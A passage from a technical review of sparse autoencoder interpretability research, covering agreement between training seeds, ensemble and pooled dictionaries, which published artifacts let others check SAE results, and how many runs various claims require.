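Dictionaries trained on the model's own text agreed less than those trained on the Pile for all five models, and less than those trained on FineWeb for four. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so the smallest gaps may be chance, but nothing in the table suggests an advantage for generated text. Cho and colleagues think that web text is already familiar to these models and that the generated text lacked variety. The first tokens of Pythia 2.8B's texts covered only 3% of its vocabulary. The method also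 requires generating new text for every language model.

### Combining several runs

If each run finds only some of the features, a team can keep several runs and use them together. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two ways of combining eight SAEs. In naive bagging, the SAEs differ only in their starting weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each SAE trains on the error that the earlier ones leave, and the ensemble adds their outputs. Gadgil and colleagues compared both with one larger SAE that had as many latents as the eight combined:

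| | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M | Agreement, Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger SAE | 0.204 | 0.987 | 0.268 | 0.948 |
| Bagging | 0.731 | 0.929 | 0.633 | 0.974 |
| Boosting | 0.680 | 0.998 | 0.583 | 0.995 |

The agreement score is lenient. Gadgil and colleagues trained five ensembles and gave each latent its highest cosine with any latent in any of the other four. For bagging, those four ensembles contain 32 separate SAEs. A latent that recurs in only 10% of runs has a 34% chance of a match somewhere in four SAEs and a 97% chance in 32:

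$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

Averaging the reconstructions is equivalent to combining all the latents into one dictionary and dividing their activations by eight. Bagging therefore does not change any decoder vector or make any individual latent more likely to recur in a new run. The higher score shows only that two large collections of latents overlap more than two small ones, which is useful for coverage. The larger SAE is also a weak baseline, because its score of 0.204 on Pythia is close to the 0.16 expected by chance for two dictionaries of 32,768 latents in the same number of dimensions.

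Both ensembles take more compute to train than a single SAE of the base size, because each contains eight SAEs. With boosting, the SAEs also have to run one after another, both in training and in use. The ensembles have more latents active on each token, and bagging can keep up to eight copies of the same feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues also start from several runs, but they remove the copies and end with a dictionary of ordinary size. They go through the latents of all the source SAEs one at a time. A latent with decoder vector $d$ joins the pool $U$ only if it is not too close to anything already there:

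$$\max_{u \in U} \cos(d, u) < 0.7$$

They then use the source runs to estimate each pooled latent's probability of reappearing, and keep the 16,384 latents with the highest values. They initialize a new SAE with these latents and train it for about 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of the billion tokens in one of their ordinary runs. For comparison, they build other SAEs from the latents least likely to reappear and from a random selection of the pool.

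The unstable share of the selected dictionary fell as the number of source runs grew. Even with four source runs, most selected latents had high reappearance probabilities. After the brief training, the SAE built from the latents most likely to reappear explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. The SAE built from the latents least likely to reappear did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time.

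On other tests, the pooled SAE scored close to an ordinary SAE, with some scores higher and some lower. The accuracy of the best single latent at predicting a concept rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the average score of automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850. On two tests that remove the latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers, scores fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

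Pooling probably works mainly by replacing latents that almost never recur, rather than by finding many more stable features. An ordinary run of this size has about 8,500 stable latents, and other runs contain largely the same ones because stable latents recur almost everywhere. By this estimate, pooling fills nearly 8,000 places in the dictionary with the best latents, drawn from many runs, that recur in only some of them. This fits the earlier observation that the selected latents had probabilities down to about 0.3. Since brief training lowered some of these probabilities, longer training might undo part of the gain.

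Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their result applies only to dictionaries assembled from several runs. It shows that a dictionary can combine high stability with good reconstruction, but not that a single training run can produce one that does. The method's main drawback is the compute needed for the source runs, since ten runs take about ten times as much as one. Selecting latents that reappear across runs also discards rare ones, whether or not they are meaningful, so the method would probably lose a latent like the one for Supreme Court citations. A team that adopts the method could test it by building two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and matching their latents.

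### Whether agreement shows that a dictionary is right

Agreement between dictionaries is evidence that they are correct only to the extent that wrong dictionaries would have disagreed. If every team fixed its decoder to the same list of random vectors, for example, the published dictionaries would agree perfectly but contain no information about the language model. So even if a model has exactly one correct dictionary, which all successful runs must find, runs can also agree without succeeding.

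A shared starting point weakens that evidence. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs from the same seed, one on the Pile and one on Dolma, another broad text collection. The average matched cosine was about 0.8 and the latents were in almost the same order, which is far more agreement than between SAEs trained from different seeds. Wang and colleagues suspect that later latents barely move during training, which would mean that much of the match comes from the shared starting weights. The order of the latents did change little from those weights. The same risk applies to *Gemma Scope*, which used a single seed.

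The archetypal method may have a similar problem. In Fel and colleagues' published code, every decoder vector starts as one of the cluster centres, with no correction. Runs that use the same centres therefore begin with identical decoders even if their seeds differ, whereas ordinary SAEs begin with unrelated ones. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres would show how much of the rise from 0.54 to 0.93 comes from the starting point and how much from the constraint. Clustering a fresh sample of data for each run would be a further check.

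The constraint also makes the decoder vectors within one dictionary more alike. About 17% of the total squared length of the archetypal dictionary lies along a single direction, compared with 0.7% for the TopK dictionary. Fel and colleagues regard this concentration as useful structure, but a large common component also raises the agreement expected by chance.

Separate runs can also make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues created artificial data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time, and trained ten seeds of each design:

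| SAE | Match between runs | Match to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The TopK SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, so they shared some of their errors. They also agreed with each other slightly more than the Matryoshka SAEs did, but recovered the true features slightly less well. In the artificial data of Song and colleagues, agreement and recovery rose together, so whether agreement can be used as a proxy for recovery depends on the data.

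The ordered SAE did best on both measures here, so agreement between seeds isn't the only evidence in its favour. On a second artificial dataset, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, it recovered the features only about as well as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs and had a higher reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues helped the ordered SAE on the first dataset by freezing its latents one after another during training, a step they left out for the language models.

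Fel and colleagues tested recovery in images using collages. They made 12 sets of 2,000 collages, with each collage combining four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries with exactly one latent per object. For each object, they found the latent and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. The table shows this accuracy alongside the agreement scores for DINOv2. The last two rows are forms of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older family of methods for splitting data into parts.

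| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Convex NMF agreed across runs as well as the archetypal SAE did but was worse than an ordinary TopK SAE at recovering objects. Its accuracy was barely above the roughly 0.71 that a latent would get by never firing, assuming one set for each list length. High agreement alone doesn't produce good recovery, so the archetypal SAE's accuracy of 0.94 is evidence for it beyond its agreement across runs, and the strongest evidence that any of these methods offers. That figure comes from small artificial datasets, but the archetypal SAE also did better than TopK on a test with real classifiers. For a vision transformer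 and about 32,000 latents, the average cosine between each class direction and its closest decoder vector was 0.29 with TopK and up to 0.50 with the archetypal SAE.

Nobody has a list of true features for a language model, so the evidence for language models is less direct. For the weight penalty, that evidence is mainly the steering results, which exclude many latents. The penalty also raised the correlation between a latent's explanation score and its steering success, but only from 0.06 to 0.14.

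When Wang and colleagues stitched latents from an ordered SAE with 65,536 latents into one with 4,096, 34% of them added information that the smaller SAE lacked, compared with 74% for BatchTopK. They conclude that the small ordered dictionary is more complete. But both dictionaries in each comparison had the same design, so the larger ordered SAE may instead have learned less that was new.

An ensemble can have the highest agreement and still be the least useful dictionary for a task. Gadgil and colleagues trained a profession classifier on biased data, then removed the 20 latents most strongly linked to gender. On a scale where 0 is the biased classifier and 1 is a classifier trained on balanced data, the score for professors and nurses was 0.066 with boosting, 0.047 with the larger SAE and 0.021 with bagging. Bagging also scored lowest for the other three pairs of professions, although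 it had the highest agreement on every model where they measured it. They suggest that the bagged dictionary contains more than 20 similar gender latents, so some remain after 20 are removed. All the scores are close to 0, so none of the dictionaries removed much of the bias.

The clearest conflict between agreement and faithfulness in a language model comes from training SAEs on model-generated text. These SAEs usually agreed less across seeds than those trained on web text, yet they did best in 12 of 18 tests that used SAE outputs to classify text. In five of seven models, they also had fewer of what Cho and colleagues call fake features, which are latents that fire often on random strings of tokens. SAEs trained on FineWeb, a web-text dataset, disturbed the language model's predictions considerably more than those trained on model-generated text when their reconstructions replaced its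 activations. A team that chose its training text by agreement alone would usually have picked web text and missed these differences.

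## What weights, code, activation caches and sweep results each let others check

How much of this work another team can check depends on what the original team publishes. Most releases centre on the final weights, but the original team also has code, settings, text, stored activations, intermediate checkpoints and the results of other runs. These allow different checks, and their sizes differ by a factor of more than ten million.

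The table gives the storage for one SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B. A site is a place in the network whose activations an SAE reconstructs. All figures assume four bytes per number.

| Artifact | Size |
|---|---|
| Final weights | 3.8 GB |
| Weights from eight further seeds | 30 GB |
| Training text, as token numbers | 32 GB |
| Log of the batches in order | 8 MB |
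| Activation cache | 115 TB |
| 100 intermediate checkpoints with optimizer state | 1.1 TB |

The two main figures follow from the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's activations:

$$\text{cache: } 8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}$$

$$\text{weights: } 2 \times 131{,}072 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes}$$

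The factor of two in the second line covers the encoder and the decoder. The cache for one site takes as much space as about 30,000 dictionaries. It is also 3,584 times as large as the tokenized text, because the language model produces 3,584 activation values for each token.

Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 PiB of activations for *Gemma Scope*. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB of data and trained over a trillion parameters, which would take up only about 4 TB at 32 bits each.

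### Final weights

With an SAE's final weights and the language model, anyone can run new text to see which tokens activate a latent, and can ablate the latent or steer with it. They can also recompute quality scores, as Delisle and Tan (2026) did in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* for 44 SAEs from four public releases, using Wikipedia text.

Delisle and Tan found that the usual reconstruction score can be misleading. In many language models, a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a good overall score even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. One *Gemma Scope 2* SAE, at layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, missed 12% of the total variance but 27% of the variance outside that direction. They needed none of the original training data to find this.

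An SAE's weights are of little use without access to the language model's activations. Lieberum and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic trained some of their large SAEs on proprietary models, which makes it harder for other researchers to build on the work. OpenAI published a viewer for its 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE. Readers can use it to judge whether a description of a latent fits the displayed examples, but not to test the latent on their own text or ablate it.

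*REINS-SAE*, a set of SAEs for Qwen3.5 models, is an example of a weights-only release. It accompanies a 2026 paper on steering models toward refusing requests, and a separate repository holds the code for the method and its evaluation. The weights release includes neither the training text nor the text used to interpret the latents. Another team can repeat the steering experiments with the same latents, but can't tell from these weights alone whether a retrained SAE would contain similar ones.

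Publishing more dictionaries doesn't necessarily let others check seed dependence. The original *Gemma Scope* contains over 2,000 SAEs, including several sparsity levels for each site, but they all started from the same seed.

### Weights from further seeds

With a second set of weights, others can measure which latents recur. The code repository for Paulo and Belrose's paper, EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* (2024), has a script for matching two SAEs, a notebook for plotting the paper's figures and a link to all the trained SAEs. It also includes the results of the slower matchings, because matching large dictionaries takes a long time.

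Anyone can use these files to recalculate the 42% overlap between the Pythia SAEs. They could also apply the looser, decoder-only rule to the same SAEs to measure how much the matching rule affects the overlap. One additional seed of the main Pythia SAE takes up 201 MB in EleutherAI's repository, so all nine seeds need only about 1.8 GB.

The extra seeds in *Gemma Scope 2* allow similar comparisons for larger models. The suite also includes extra seeds for transcoders and crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once. Because the seeds cover only one combination of dictionary size and L0, outsiders can't use them to study how overlap changes with either.

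McDougall and colleagues started each SAE for the chat versions of Gemma 3 from the finished SAE for the corresponding base model, then trained it on chat data. A close match between a chat SAE and its base SAE is therefore weak evidence that an independently trained chat SAE would learn the same latents.

Training with more seeds can change which findings look reliable. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they ablated each one. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no decoder match in another run. Of 50 latents chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

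The same dominant direction that distorts the reconstruction score explains much of this result. A TopK SAE can build that direction from many different combinations of latents, so each run learns its own combination. Ablating one of these latents does a lot of damage because the latents' unwanted effects no longer cancel out. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without this direction and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. A researcher with only one dictionary could not have seen that the original ranking depended so heavily on the seed.

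The result also qualifies Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents matter little for reconstruction, because their averages over random groups are weak evidence about the few latents at the top of a ranking.

Training with extra seeds doesn't test other sources of randomness. EleutherAI trained every seed on the same data in the same order, so the effect of reshuffling can't be measured from these weights. Comparing the weights also can't reveal a mistake in the training code, because every run would repeat it.

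If a team has already trained several seeds, publishing them costs little. Training a new one is more expensive. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,072 latents takes 45 milliseconds per batch on eight TPUv3 chips, a type of Google AI processor. With 4,096 activations per batch, one run takes about a day:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045 \text{ s} \approx 88{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 24 \text{ hours}$$

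This does not include the time needed to produce the activations.

### Training code and configuration

Training code can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the weights. The forum post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* presents SAEs released with their training code. In a later update, the author reports a bug in the step for reviving dead latents. The code computed $\exp(\text{ReLU}(z))$ instead of $\exp(z)$, where $z$ is a latent's value before the activation function.

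The difference matters because $z$ is negative for a dead latent, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The result is then always 1, so the encoder gets no gradient that could revive the latent. The SAEs were still quite good, and those for later layers had few dead latents, which the author attributes to their smaller dictionaries. Someone who looked only at the weights might therefore have concluded that the revival step worked.

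A missing setting can cause trouble even for a team that only wants to evaluate SAE. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) contains TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with $k$ set to 50 or 100. The report explains that training excluded activations of extremely large size but gives no cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. The table shows the fraction of variance that three SAEs with $k = 50$ failed to reconstruct in Qwen3 8B:

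| Layer | No cutoff | 5 times median | 10 times median | 20 times median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

An SAE that always predicted the average activation would have an error of 1. At layer 7, the SAE appears useless without a cutoff, although the cutoffs exclude only 0.8% of activations. At layer 30, the SAE looks four times as accurate with the highest cutoff as with the other two. This is because the highest cutoff keeps the large activations, which account for most of the variance and which this SAE reconstructs well. If the cutoff used in training were published, other researchers could tell which of these figures describes the conditions the SAE was trained under.

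The measured error also depends on the length of the text passages. For the same released Pythia-160M SAE, Delisle and Tan measured an error of 0.024 with 128-token passages, 0.063 with 512 tokens and 0.119 with 2,049 tokens. The difference comes mainly from the dominant direction, which accounted for 88% of the variance with the shortest passages and 33% with the longest. The error outside that direction barely changed, from 0.194 to 0.178.

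OpenAI provides the weights and training code for its GPT-2 SAEs, and a separate file that defines the architecture. Before applying the encoder, Delisle and Tan had to subtract the average across each activation's coordinates, scale the result to a standard length and subtract the decoder bias. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists some of the remaining settings. For example, its page for an SAE at layer 2 gives OpenWebText as the dataset and 64 tokens as the passage length. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs need less preparation because Lieberum and colleagues folded the scaling of the activations into the published weights.

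A configuration file released with each SAE can also help readers correct errors in the documentation. McDougall and colleagues provide such files for *Gemma Scope 2*. The introductory page for the 4B chat model's SAEs says in one place that they were trained on the 270M base model, apparently because someone copied the text from another page. Readers could also catch this mistake from the size of the weight matrices, since the two models have activations of different dimensions, but they couldn't catch a wrong learning rate or passage length that way.

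Code alone doesn't fix every setting. The EleutherAI training library uses a default dataset if the user names none, and its default learning rate depends on the number of latents. If a later version changes these defaults, the same command will train a different SAE. The code for *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) avoids this by specifying the exact version of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library.

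Individual developers and small teams can also document their runs thoroughly. In *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, juiceb0xc0de lists the seed, learning rate, batch size and stopping rule for 30 SAEs and links to logs of every training step. Readers can use such logs to check whether reconstruction had levelled off when a run stopped. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) makes all its code, data and trained SAEs public. These files usually take up little space, so the main effort is in making them usable by others.

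### Text and its order

With the training text, others can retrain a dictionary on the same data and change only the seed. Without it, they have to change both, and *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that the text can matter more than the seed.

For a public dataset, a short set of instructions can replace the 32 GB of token numbers. Paulo and Belrose used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* gives more detail, stating that its SAEs process documents in file order, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and skip the first activation of each sequence. With such rules and the exact version of the dataset and tokenizer, another team can recover the same tokens.

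This is not possible with the large company suites. Lieberum and colleagues describe the *Gemma Scope* text only as coming from the same distribution as the pretraining text of the first Gemma models, and the Qwen Team sampled its text from in-house pretraining data. Publishing token IDs would not avoid any legal or privacy restrictions, since anyone with the tokenizer can turn the IDs back into text.

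The chat SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* are easier to approximate. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from the OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M datasets and had the Gemma models write the responses. The prompts and language models are public, as are the base SAEs that provide the starting weights. Another team would still have to generate new responses, so it could repeat the procedure but not the exact run.

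Access to the training text would also help explain gaps in a dictionary. When Lieberum and colleagues tested *Gemma Scope* on different kinds of text, it did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. An outside team can confirm the poor score but can't measure how much French or German the SAEs were trained on. With the training text, the team could check whether a feature missing from the dictionary was rare in that text.

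The complete text would not be enough to repeat a *Gemma Scope* training run, because the jobs did not all see the same batches in the same order. Each job kept track of the batches it had processed. A full log for 8 billion tokens would have about 2 million entries, or roughly 8 MB at four bytes each. To make the log useful, the team would also have to record how it shuffled activations into batches. If the shuffling is random but repeatable, its seed is enough.

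### Activation caches

Another team can often do without the activation cache, even though it is by far the largest artifact. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, the guide to a training library, explains that producing activations requires the language model and the dataset. If both are public, the code and settings are enough to regenerate the cache. EleutherAI's library computes activations during training instead of storing them. According to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this makes trying other settings slower because the language model has to process the text again.

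Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations because they wanted to train many SAEs on them. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They add that computing activations during training would be preferable if the exact settings were known in advance, as they are for a team repeating a single published run. Downloading 104 TiB at one gigabit per second would also take nearly 11 days.

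A published activation cache is most useful when the text is not public, because it lets outside teams train new seeds or other architectures on exactly the inputs used to train the original SAEs. Nobody outside Google can now do this for *Gemma Scope*. But activations contain a lot of information about the tokens that produced them, so the reasons for withholding the text may also apply to the cache. If the language model is private too, outsiders could train SAEs on the cache but couldn't check what their latents do in the model.

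Caches for small models are much easier to share. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM* describes a cache of 300 million GPT-2 activations in cloud storage, which would take about 0.9 TB at 32 bits per value. Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment used 1 billion tokens, so caching its activations would take about 3 TB. The 96 dictionaries from that experiment would take less than 10 GB in total.

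Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an activation cache for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Activations for 3 billion tokens at a single layer took up about 33 TB after compression. One server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such servers needed about six hours. To reach this speed, the software batches tokens from unrelated documents together and splits long documents, so Goodfire stores the source document and position of every activation. A published cache would need to include this information so that users could trace activations back to the text.

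Releasing a sample of the cache would be a practical compromise, since about a million activations from Gemma 2 9B take up only 15 GB. Another team could process the same tokens and compare its activations with the sample to check whether it had used the wrong layer, left out a scaling step or split the text differently. The sample would be far too small for retraining a large SAE, and its tokens would have to be public.

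### Intermediate checkpoints and exact reruns

Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights from earlier in training. Another team can use them to see when a latent took on its final direction, but checkpoints from one seed don't show whether other runs would learn the same latent. If checkpoints from two seeds are available, the team can also track how the overlap between the two dictionaries changes, without training anything itself.

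Checkpoints can also show that more training is not better for every purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* provides SAEs for all 64 layers of a Qwen model, saved after 50 million and 110 million tokens of programming text. The earlier SAEs did better on text from the model's reasoning, with a loss of 8.5% compared with 16% for the later ones, by the suite's own measure. A user with only the final weights couldn't have made this comparison.

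A team also needs the optimizer state to resume training exactly from a checkpoint. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. At 32 bits per number, storing them would increase a Gemma checkpoint from 3.8 to 11.3 GB. EleutherAI published this state for some of its runs, and in one transcoder folder the optimizer file takes up 207 of 411 MB. A team can use a final optimizer state to continue a run, but not to replay earlier steps.

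With a series of checkpoints, another team could test a published run without repeating all of it. They could start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded batches and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If a day-long run had 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, each stretch would take about 15 minutes on the original hardware. If a few stretches matched, that would be good evidence that the published procedure produced the weights, but it would not show whether the original team had discarded other runs.

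For a rerun from the beginning, publishing the starting weights is safer than publishing the seed alone, because the same seed can produce different random numbers in another program or version. In the *Gemma Scope* setup, only the decoder's starting directions are random, so the starting decoder is enough. For the SAE in the table, it would take 1.9 GB. Publishing it would also let other teams test how much of the similarity between *Gemma Scope* dictionaries comes from their common seed.

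Even with all of these files, a rerun may not produce identical weights. Small rounding differences between GPUs can grow during training. Regenerating the activations can introduce more rounding differences, because fast inference software may group tokens into different batches each time. A mismatch in the final digits therefore doesn't show that the original description was wrong.

A better test is to train two dictionaries with the same seed, data and data order on different hardware, then match their latents. If nearly all of them match, hardware contributes little to the differences seen between seeds. If the overlap is no higher than between different seeds, publishing the seed does little to help others reproduce a particular dictionary. The measured overlap would also give outside teams a realistic standard for judging their own reruns.

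### Sweep results

Sweep results show whether a finding depends on the settings a team chose to publish. In one sweep, Delisle and Tan trained five seeds of a GPT-2 TopK SAE at each of four strengths of an added penalty on large latent activations. The share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 6.4% without the penalty to 94.9% at the highest strength, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. If they had published only the SAEs trained without the penalty, readers might have concluded that important latents in GPT-2 rarely recur whatever the training objective.

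Scores for a sweep take up a few kilobytes, but others need the weights to apply a new measure. Delisle and Tan's SAEs are small, with 3,072 latents for GPT-2, so the weights for all 20 runs would take up less than 400 MB. At the scale of *Gemma Scope*, 20 SAEs with 131,072 latents each would take up about 75 GB. By the earlier estimate, training each one would take a day on eight chips.

*Gemma Scope* includes the weights from some of its sweeps. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs with different sparsity levels and, for one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with six dictionary sizes from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. Other researchers can use the different sizes to study how larger dictionaries split features. But the team also ran sweeps to choose the bandwidth, a setting that controls how the thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs learn, and reports only that 0.001 gave a good trade-off.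 Readers can't tell how much worse other values were, or whether they would have changed which latents the SAEs learned.

A full record should include failed runs and the range of settings tried. When Delisle and Tan compared architectures, Gated SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B shared only 47% of their most important latents, but they noted that one seed diverged. Without that note, readers might have attributed the low figure to the architecture. Readers can tell that Song and colleagues' best ReLU SAE lay at the edge of the tested range only because they reported the range.

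A sweep with one seed per setting can't separate the effect of a setting from chance. If a dictionary with a lower L0 contains a latent that its neighbour in the sweep lacks, the change in sparsity may have caused the difference, or the latent may appear in only some runs. Using the same seed throughout doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the effect of a setting may differ between seeds. Training a few extra seeds at two or three points in the sweep would give a first estimate of that variation.

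## Whether replication needs several seeds, and how many

Researchers disagree about whether a study based on an SAE should train it more than once. The answer depends largely on what the study claims. Anyone can check a claim about one published latent without further training, but a claim that a model lacks some feature can remain doubtful even after dozens of training runs.

### The dispute over consistency

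Song and colleagues make the fullest case for repeated training. In the 2025 version of their position paper, they call agreement between runs an essential criterion for judging SAEs, and several of their reasons are practical. People or language models have to label thousands of latents, and a team that retrains its SAE must redo this work unless it can match the new latents to the old ones. Researchers who use latents to steer a model, remove a bias or make a model forget a topic assume that those latents are well defined. If a latent appears in only one run, the result of using it may be an accident of that run. Recurrence matters even more when the training data is private, because outsiders can't check the labels against the data.

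In the conference version, Song and colleagues ask for less. They recommend reporting PW-MCC when a team develops architectures, builds benchmarks or trains SAEs for others to reuse. For a one-off study with a fixed architecture, they accept that longer training or a broader sweep may be a better use of compute, as long as the team treats the missing score as a limitation. By this standard, the publisher of a large suite such as *Gemma Scope* should train several seeds, but a team that uses one of its dictionaries need not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also advises reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, though it notes that combining seeds takes more compute.

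Paulo and Belrose doubt that there is a universal set of features to converge on. They describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can themselves be subdivided. On this view, a latent that fails to recur isn't necessarily a mistake, since another run may have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science when its parts are stable, and that a PW-MCC of about 0.80 shows how much stability is possible. That figure is an average, however, and in their TopK comparison on Pythia-160M, about 2,700 of the 16,384 latents had a partner with a cosine below 0.58.

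Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, but they acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task. Their advice works best when the task has its own measure of success, such as whether steering changes the output as intended. A dictionary that passes such a test is useful whether or not another seed would produce the same latents. But a team that tries several dictionaries and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck, so it needs fresh data for the final test. With only one seed per size, it also can't tell whether the size or the seed made the difference.

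The best argument for working from a single run comes from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that simpler methods have often beaten SAEs at detecting or steering toward a concept that someone has already named. Those methods are less suited to listing concepts that nobody has thought of, which is where they think SAEs are most useful. Their main example is a method for finding out what makes readers engage with news headlines:

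1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the latents whose activity predicts engagement.
3. Have a language model describe each one, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests receive more engagement".

Researchers can then label the headlines for the concept directly, without the latent. If the latent was unreliable, the hypothesis may fail this test, but the error doesn't carry over into the conclusion.

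The follow-up test guards against false hypotheses, but it can't identify ones that the run missed. Another seed might have produced a latent that predicts engagement better. A team can therefore report the hypotheses it confirmed from one run, but it can't claim that they are the most important ones.

Song and colleagues agree that exploring a single run is useful, but they ask researchers to measure stability when they make causal claims, verify safety or say they have found a model's canonical features. Some researchers object that circuits and higher-level concepts matter more than individual latents. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit built from latents is hard to validate if those latents change from run to run.

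They also warn against filtering latents by consistency. Latents for minority groups, languages with little training text or uncommon behaviours may recur less often because what they represent is rare, and researchers who discard unstable latents could overlook them. This is a good reason to publish stability scores without removing the latents that score badly.

### What one dictionary can support

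One dictionary is enough to test a claim that a particular latent in a published SAE fires on legal citations, since anyone can run new text through the published weights. The main uncertainty is in the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in automated explanation scores comes from a team's choices about how to do the scoring, though its estimates are approximate because it used only 100 to 267 latents per condition. A team can help others check its label by reporting how it chose the passages for scoring and which language model it used to score them.

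A stronger claim is that the language model represents legal citations. The latent is a reason to suspect this, but SAEs trained on random networks also contain latents with convincing explanations. For better evidence, the team could test the language model directly. They could collect passages with and without legal citations, test whether the model's activations distinguish them, and check whether changing the activations along the relevant direction affects its predictions. One dictionary is enough for this, because it is only used to find a hypothesis to test.

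Peng, Movva and colleagues describe such a case, from work by Lindsey and colleagues with a close relative of the SAE. A language model had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and Lindsey and colleagues then confirmed this with intervention experiments.

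Without such tests, more seeds help, because finding a latent again across seeds is evidence that it reflects something the model learned. Failing to find it again is only weak evidence that it doesn't, as the latent for Supreme Court citations showed.

One dictionary can't support the claim that the model has no feature for legal citations. It supports only the narrower statement that this SAE has no latent for them. If a feature receives a latent in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $N$ independently trained dictionaries all lack it is

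$$(1-p)^N.$$

It takes five dictionaries to have less than a 5% chance of missing a feature that appears in half of all runs, and 29 for one that appears in a tenth of runs. In the nine Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, about 11,500 latents per SAE, or 103,000 in all, had no match in any other run. A search of any one dictionary would miss more than 90,000 of them. Some may be meaningless or have a partner just below the matching threshold, but there are too many to ignore.

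Extra seeds don't help if the dictionary is too small for the feature, because $p$ may then be close to zero. Leask and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. To show that a feature is absent, a team should therefore also try larger dictionaries and train a classifier on labelled examples. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present even though no latent represents it, but if it fails, the model may still encode the information in a form that this type of classifier can't detect.

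Counting features is harder still, because the count depends on dictionary size as well as seed. Larger SAEs divide some latents and combine others, so even if every seed at one size gives about 40 features for chemical elements, a dictionary twice as large might consistently give 70. Training several seeds at one size therefore shows how much the count varies at that size, but not how many features the model has. A comparison is easier to defend. If latents for chemical elements outnumber those for colours at every size and seed tested, that finding doesn't depend on one exact count.

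Counts also assume that latents correspond one to one, which often isn't true. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two small SAEs, each with a latent that responds most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The researchers treated each latent's mean squared activation as a quantity to distribute among the latents of the other SAE, giving preference to those that fire on the same tokens. Almost 99% of the first latent's total went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's total. The second latent therefore seems to cover what the first does and more, so it is unclear whether a count should treat them as the same feature.

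### How many runs one latent requires

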